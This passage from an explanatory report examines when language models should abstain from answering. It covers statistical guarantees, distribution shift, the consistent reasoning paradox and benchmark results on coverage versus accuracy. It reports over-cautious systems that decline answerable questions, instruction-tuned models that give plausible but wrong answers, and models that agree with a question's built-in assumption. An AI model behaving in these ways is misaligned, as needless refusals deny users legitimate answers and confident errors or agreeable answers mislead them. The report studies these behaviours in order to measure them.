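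The replacement method starts from a strict threshold found to be safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited amount. The extra security reduces coverage. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the earlier method let the model Qwen2.5-32B answer nearly every question, with 16% of the answers wrong. The new method let it answer about 78%, with 8% wrong. Both error rates were below the 20% target, so the new method withheld many answers that the target would have allowed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the new method let the smaller Qwen2.5-7B answer only 0.4%, compared with 35% under the earlier method.

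### What is promised

Dong and Shinnou guarantee that, in our example, the procedure has at least a 95% probability of either choosing a threshold with a true selective risk of at most 10% or choosing none. This probability is how often the procedure works across possible sets of held-out questions, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

A 95% confidence level does not mean that 95% of the chosen thresholds are safe. If a company applied the procedure to 100 models that could not meet the target at any threshold, up to about five might qualify by luck, and all of those guarantees would be false. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that their stated confidence does not apply to the cases that pass.

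Their guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over the held-out data used to set the final threshold. One set of held-out questions might lead to a threshold with a 5% risk and another to one with a 15% risk. If the two were equally likely and released the same number of answers, the average risk would meet a 10% target, but a customer who received the second threshold would have a system that did not.

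Even when the threshold is safe, the promised error rate is an average over all the answers released. At B's middle threshold, 7% of the 600 verdicts are wrong, but among the 300 less confident ones, 33 are wrong, or 11%, which is above the 10% target. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA. About 23% of the answers their method added to the initial safe set were wrong, although the overall error rate was far below the 20% target.

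The errors may also be concentrated in one subject, as A's are in rare drugs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a threshold that keeps the average error below 10% can leave the rate for hard questions far above it. More data would not solve this, because the guarantee concerns only the average. A pharmacist who wants a promise about rare drugs needs a separate test on questions about them. Thirty error-free answers would show only that the risk of error on such questions was below about 10%.

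### When new questions differ from the held-out ones

All these guarantees depend on the held-out questions resembling the ones users will ask. In Kotte's results, the guarantees held up very well when the held-out and test questions came from the same collection. Over five random splits of the data, the best of three methods certified 409 combinations of model, task, confidence measure and target, and only one exceeded its target on the test questions.

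Kotte then set thresholds on one collection and used them on another, for example moving from TriviaQA to a different set of factual questions. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. These were severe tests, since without abstention the average error on the new questions was at least 40% in every case. A method that kept adjusting its threshold using feedback on which released answers were wrong also failed in 14 cases. But when the questions changed gradually, it cut the share of failures from 60% to 4%.

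A stricter monitor, which released answers only when it could certify their risk, met the target in all 16 cases. But it needed the right answers even to questions on which the system had abstained. Kotte proves that a method cannot guarantee the target at every moment, unless it never answers, if it receives feedback only on the answers it releases and the questions may change in any way. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee for changing conditions, in which the possible excess over the target shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Reducing that excess to a tenth would take about 100 times as many questions, so early users have less protection than later ones.

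Some researchers therefore set thresholds on held-out data without promising a particular error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee, for example when the questions change.

### Buying a guarantee with silence

Kotte calculates the least abstention with which a system could meet a given target. Suppose a system would get a share *μ* of all questions wrong if it answered everything, and the target is *α*. At best, every answer it withholds is a wrong one. If it withholds a share *a* of its answers, the remaining selective risk is (*μ* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*), which is no higher than *α* only if

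*a* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

B is wrong on 15% of claims, so it would have to decline at least 10.5% of them to reach a risk of 5%. In practice it would have to decline many more, because its confidence does not perfectly separate its wrong answers from its right ones. On one set of questions in Kotte's study, models were wrong about 80% of the time on average. To reach a risk of 10%, they would have had to decline at least 78% of the questions, even with perfect confidence estimates.

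The formula gives a minimum, and developers can choose to abstain more. With three thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, 39 error-free answers are enough to certify a selective risk below 10%. If B's strictest threshold released only its 39 most confident verdicts out of 1,000, and all were right, B would have the same 10% guarantee at 4% coverage as it has at 60% in our example. Both guarantees would be valid, but a pharmacist would get 15 times as many answers at 60% coverage. A buyer therefore needs to see the coverage next to the promised risk, measured on the same questions.

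### The consistent reasoning paradox

Every guarantee so far permits some wrong answers. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study a stricter standard in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They call an AI trustworthy if, for every input in a given class, it either answers correctly (within a set tolerance) or says "I don't know". A system that always declines meets this standard, as it does the earlier standard of never being wrong, although they acknowledge that it would not be very useful.

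The paradox arises when a system has to solve the same problem in different wordings. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, and the problem is to find how long to run each to minimize the total time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the best plan is to run only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both deliver 1/2, any split of the two seconds between them is equally good.

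The question can specify each rate with a computer program that calculates it to any desired precision, and infinitely many programs describe the same number. Increasingly precise calculations will eventually reveal any difference between two rates, but if the rates are equal, the calculations will never rule out a tiny difference.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some collections of problems like this one:

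- If each problem comes in only one fixed wording, there is an AI that solves them all.
- Any AI that answers every wording of every problem gives infinitely many wrong answers.
- An AI with a time limit can accept every wording and never be wrong, by saying "I don't know" when time runs out. With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single solution.

Suppose we divide the inputs into those the AI should answer and those it should decline by saying "I don't know." Without an adjustable time limit, a trustworthy AI that follows this division exists if and only if some program can always determine which group an input belongs to, and some program correctly answers everything in the first group.

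The first requirement is easier to meet if users can keep raising the time limit. A program must eventually recognise every input that the AI should answer and never accept one that it should decline, but it does not have to reach a decision about the others. In the dosing example, the AI can therefore answer whenever the rates differ and decline whenever they are equal. An AI without an adjustable time limit could not follow that pattern exactly.

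The theorem has little bearing on practical systems such as A. Our field has 1,000 claims in fixed wordings, and a program could in principle store the right verdict on each in a table, so it could produce any pattern of answers and abstentions, including a right answer to every claim. A makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or judges its confidence badly, and neither problem comes from the limits of computation that the theorem describes.

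The theorem does not give an error rate. The "infinitely many" questions an AI gets wrong could be a tiny share of the questions people ask. The proof uses a particular AI's program code to construct questions that AI gets wrong, and these questions can be slightly longer than the code. Bastounis and colleagues expect failures on much shorter questions too, and show chatbots making mistakes on some, but these examples are not enough to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

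Their claim that an AI cannot be "almost sure" also concerns only the worst case. They prove that no checking program, even a randomized one, can detect wrong answers with a probability above one half on *every* input in the collection. A checker could still be right about 99% of the questions asked in a pharmacy. The statistical guarantees above are compatible with the theorem because they concern averages over a particular mix of questions.

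### Declining before there is an answer

Most of the methods in this section generate an answer and then decide whether to release it. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, calls this statistical abstention and contrasts it with structural abstention, in which a system declines because it has no way to express the request. Wu's example is a system that used a company database to answer questions from sales staff for about two years.

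The system had a few thousand question templates, written by people who knew the database. A typical template covered the sales of a product family in a city. A language model helped users complete vague requests, but it did not write the database query. The software identified the products, places, dates and measures in the request and looked for a matching template. If it found one, it restated the question and asked the user to confirm it. Fixed rules then turned the question into a query, and the database calculated the figure. If none matched, the system asked for missing details or suggested questions it could answer.

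The design can catch requests that look clear but have no single right answer. Some shops in the database belonged to two categories, so adding the two categories' sales would count those shops twice. A model that writes its own queries might return a plausible total with no warning about the overlap. Wu's system had no template for the combination, so it asked the user to choose one category.

This approach needs no confidence estimate and no held-out questions to set a threshold. If users start asking new kinds of questions, the system should mainly abstain more often, whereas a statistical threshold may let more errors through. The fixed list of templates also satisfies the first of Bastounis and colleagues' requirements, because the software can always determine whether a request fits a template.

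The second requirement, that the answers be correct, is harder to guarantee. A badly written template gives a wrong figure every time someone uses it, and users may confirm a question without reading it carefully. Wu promises only that no language model invented the figure, and does not report accuracy or coverage. Wu also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the report's central claim, that visible refusals serve these users better than fluent but wrong answers.

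Structural abstention works best when people ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly and cannot check the answers themselves. A pharmacy could use it to look up pairs of drugs in a reviewed database and decline to answer if a pair was missing. It would be much less useful for an unusual question about a patient's symptoms. Wu suggests sending such questions to a language model with statistical abstention, but the pharmacist would need to know which part of the system had answered, because the two would not be equally reliable.

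## What do tests of current systems show?

Systems A and B differ much more in how often they answer than in how often their answers are right. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, found the same pattern in nine real systems. Three were search engines, three were language models that answered from memory, and three were AI Overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show alongside their links.

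The questions came from real search logs. Liu and colleagues started with queries for which human annotators had found a passage containing the answer. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 to pick out the queries with a checkable yes-or-no answer and to extract that answer from the passage. This left 12,165 questions, more than half of them about health.

The researchers collected the replies between January and March 2026. The language models had to reply "yes", "no" or "uncertain". For the AI Overviews, three language models voted on whether each summary meant yes, no or neither. For the search engines, they simulated a "lazy" user who reads down the top ten results and accepts the first one that gives a definite answer.

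| System | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Search | 95.5% | 75.2% | 71.8% |
| Bing China | 92.2% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Sogou | 83.2% | 74.1% | 61.6% |
| Bing AI Overview | 82.5% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
| Baidu AI Overview | 79.1% | 73.8% | 58.4% |
| Sogou AI Overview | 75.9% | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.3% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.1% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
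| Qwen-Max | 42.7% | 78.9% | 33.7% |

Accuracy on answered questions varies by less than six percentage points, while the share of questions answered ranges from 43% to 96%. Qwen-Max has the highest accuracy on the questions it answers but the lowest overall accuracy.

Baidu Search gives about 38 more right answers per 100 questions than Qwen-Max, and 15 more wrong ones. Qwen-Max is therefore the best option only for users for whom one wrong answer does as much harm as about 2.6 to 3.7 right ones do good. Below that range Baidu Search is better, and above it having no answer at all is better than using Qwen-Max.

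The design explains some of the difference in coverage. The simulated user could look through ten search results for a definite answer, while a language model had only one attempt. The language models also had no access to the web, and every question was known to have an answer on a web page. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap, but the design does not explain why Qwen-Max declined more than twice as often as DeepSeek-R1 under the same conditions.

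The coverage figures also leave out questions where a system returned nothing usable. This hardly matters for eight of the systems, but Sogou produced no usable AI Overview for 3,711 of the 12,165 questions. If we count those as unanswered, its overall accuracy falls from 56% to about 39%, below DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Plus. I would count them, because a user who sees no summary is no better off than one who sees an undecided summary.

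Small differences in accuracy mean little here. When human annotators checked samples, they agreed with the automatic labels on 86% of AI Overviews and 80% of search results. DeepSeek-R1 also helped write the answer key for a test it took, but it had the lowest accuracy on the questions it answered, so any advantage can't have been large.

### Questions whose answer is no

All nine systems did better when the right answer was yes. Among definite answers, the search engines were right on more than 88% of the yes questions but only 32% to 45% of the no questions. The language models scored above 77% on yes questions and below 65% on no questions, and the AI Overviews above 82% and below 60%. (These rates leave out undecided replies, so they are not List's positive and negative reliability.)

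This weakness doesn't show in the averages because the correct answer to 68.9% of the questions was yes. A program that always answered "yes" would have had full coverage and higher overall accuracy than every system in the table except Baidu Search.

A search engine that is right on 90% of yes questions and 40% of no questions scores about 74% on this mix. If the answer to half the questions were no, it would score 65%. Someone who mostly searches to check rumours would do even worse.

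Liu and colleagues also simulated a "diligent" user, who takes a majority vote among the first three definite results. This raised accuracy on "yes" questions above 91% but left accuracy on "no" questions largely unchanged. Majority voting improves on a single result only if each result is right more than half the time, and on "no" questions the first definite result was usually wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages more often state what is true than contradict what is false, and that language models tend to give answers that agree with whatever the question assumes. They did not test either explanation. One test would be to ask each question in both forms, such as whether a food is safe and whether it is dangerous. Until somebody does this, we can't tell whether the systems are biased towards answering yes or the questions whose answer was no were harder.

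### The Omniscience benchmark

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis has tested more recent models with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall it launched in October 2026. The test covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets 3,000 open questions, once each, with no access to tools.

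In the original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent used authoritative sources to write questions meant to be answerable only by an expert. Each model was instructed to answer only if it was confident, and told that abstaining was better than being wrong. Another language model then graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right answer was 24.8, "25" was partly correct.

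The benchmark reports three main figures. Accuracy is what we have called overall accuracy. The net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It ranks systems in the same way as the threshold score does at a threshold of 0.5. The third figure is the "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

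The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions that the system did not answer correctly. System A gets 15 questions wrong and declines 700, so its rate is 15 ÷ 715, or 2.1%. System B gets 150 wrong and declines none, so its rate is 150 ÷ 150, or 100%. Any system that always gives a definite answer and makes at least one mistake has a rate of 100%, even if it is right 999 times in 1,000.

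The hallucination rate measures how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't get right. A rate of 100% therefore means that the system never abstained on those questions, not that all its answers were invented. The measure is useful, but it can rise when a system improves. If A correctly answered 600 of the claims it now declines and made no new mistakes, its selective risk would fall from 5% to 1.7%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 2.1% to 13% (15 ÷ 115).

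Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. This is a fair description of B's errors. It fits A only if A was right to decline all 700 claims, but A might have known the answers to many of them, and the rate does not distinguish needless abstentions from justified ones.

The 2025 results show that the hallucination rate can be a misleading guide to whether to believe an answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%, and Jackson and colleagues placed Haiku among the models with "higher reliability". But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Haiku was therefore right about 42% of the time when it answered and GPT-5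 about 44%, so users had no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

### Current results

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its share of wrong answers must be 22% (68 − 46). Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of answers right and 5% wrong.

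| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Right, out of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% | 46 |
| System A | 28.5% | 1.5% | 70% | 95% | 2.1% | 27 |
| System B | 85% | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% | 70 |

The two real models differ in the same direction as A and B, but the case for the more cautious one, Gemini, is much stronger. Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. B is better than A even if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good.

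Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Scores have risen quickly since the first version. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Such a model would now be far behind the leaders, even though version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

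It would do better on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. Out of those 15 points, B would earn 8.5 and A about 7.7. A system that never answered would earn 5, the same as one that answered everything and got half of it right.

These percentages describe recall of difficult facts without a search tool, but most people use models that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues also used existing models' results to make the questions hard enough, so the error rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. Memorised questions do not seem to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones.

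A single score for the whole benchmark can still hide large differences between subjects. In 2025, the leading models across its six domains came from three companies.

### Do systems abstain where they would be wrong?

Researchers can test whether a system declines the right questions by asking it questions that have no answer, or by finding out what it would have said to the questions it declined.

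*AbstentionBench* took the first approach in 2025, testing 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models about 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, but longer reasoning had a similar effect on newer models in *UtilityBench*.

Training a model to be helpful can have a similar effect. Zhao describes a comparison by Lexin Zhou and colleagues of older models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The versions adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that seemed plausible. People who checked the answers missed some errors, particularly on difficult questions.

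The second approach needs a record of the answers that a system withheld. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses this approach to compare two ways of making a model abstain. One is to train the model. TruthRL, for example, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstentions. The other leaves the model unchanged and withholds any answer that scores too low on a separate measure of confidence. The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and set the confidence filter so that both methods answered the same share of questions.

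On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined. The figure was 84.6% for a good confidence filter, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline, and about one abstention in six withheld a right answer. With a crude filter based on the probability the model gave to its own words, the original model had been wrong on only 59.5% of the declined questions.

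We can't judge the 84% figure without knowing how often the model was wrong overall. If a system declined questions at random, the share of its withheld answers that were wrong would be about the same as its overall error rate. When B releases its 600 most confident verdicts and withholds the other 400, it withholds 108 of its 150 errors. That is good selection, but only 27% of the withheld verdicts are wrong, and even a perfect filter that withheld all 150 errors would reach only 37.5%. The factual questions in these experiments were hard for small models, which makes a high figure easier to reach.

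The TruthRL models still made fewer errors than the filtered originals at the same coverage. The researchers traced this to the training, which had also taught the models to answer more questions correctly. They then trained the original models for accuracy alone and added a filter. With a filter based on the model's internal activity, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

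The filter also has a practical advantage, because developers can change its threshold at any time. Even when researchers retrained the TruthRL models with three very different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

### A filter that works on one set of questions

Terven and colleagues also found that selecting answers helped more than training the model to abstain. Their twelve training runs on Qwen3-14B produced no consistent improvement. Raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only about two percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on that threshold.

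A separate component trained to judge answers did better, but only on questions like those it was trained on. A system scores higher than one that always abstains only if its selective risk is below one minus the threshold.

| Questions | Threshold | Risk must be below | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 35% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 15% | 21% | 11.3% |
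| NQ-Open | 65% | 35% | 15% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 15% | 4% | 33.8% |

Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated the component on TriviaQA, where it met both limits. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it missed both by a wide margin. It still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's own confidence did, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Answers it rated 85% likely to be right were right much less often than that.

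Strict grading accounts for part of the failure. The researchers accepted an answer only if it matched one on a list, and when they reviewed 62 answers that this rule had marked wrong, they judged 40 to be right. They did not choose the sample to be representative, so this is not an estimate of the grading error over the whole test. Correcting those labels brought the component's score on NQ-Open close to the score for answering nothing, but not above it.

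### Following a stated threshold

In these tests, asking models for a certain level of caution did not reliably produce it. The four models from 2025 that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored no better than they would have by abstaining on every question. Moon found that small open models responded much less to the threshold. A line that mentioned "I abstain" changed their behaviour far more. Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

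Moon also looked for contradictions in individual decisions. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. The twelve model versions made contradictions of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The stated threshold may have changed how confident the models were, but that explanation would not help a user who was relying on the threshold.

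The models may have lacked either a good estimate of their own accuracy or the ability to compare it with a threshold. To distinguish these possibilities, Moon gave them the estimate, telling them, for instance, that their answer had an 80% chance of being right. They should have given that answer at a threshold of 50% and withheld it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, they abstained only about three percentage points more often at a threshold of 90% than at 50%.

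Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model in a new chat whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn the reply into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy when answering | Coverage with the outside threshold | Accuracy when answering |
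|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 50%, the "I abstain" line made the models withhold many answers that the user would have wanted. The outside threshold raised and lowered caution as intended, but it needed suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to another collection, PopQA, at a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them.

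The 2026 experiments on training and stated thresholds used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may understate how well the leading systems perform. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that a strong model can be highly accurate and still show considerable restraint when prompted to. People outside Google cannot tell from the published scores how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

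### Right once and right every time

In most of these tests, models answer each question once. Jackson and colleagues justified this by repeating the original Omniscience test ten times for a sample of models and finding that the index barely changed. But the index can stay the same even if a model gets different questions right on each run.

Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested for this instability with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They developed it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

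If each model had always failed the same questions and always got the others right, its score would have stayed at about 97%. The fall means that models got some questions right in one variant and wrong in another. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every try would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, so occasional errors spread over many questions could produce a drop of this size. Some of the variants may also have been harder than the originals.

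The team built the questions from known failures, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the result gives no error rate for a pharmacist who types in the names of two drugs. It does show that one right answer is limited evidence about the next answer to the same question. Measuring reliability on the propensity reading therefore takes more than one try per question. This includes the questions behind A's 285 right verdicts if A's replies vary, because some of those verdicts might have been different on another day or with another wording.
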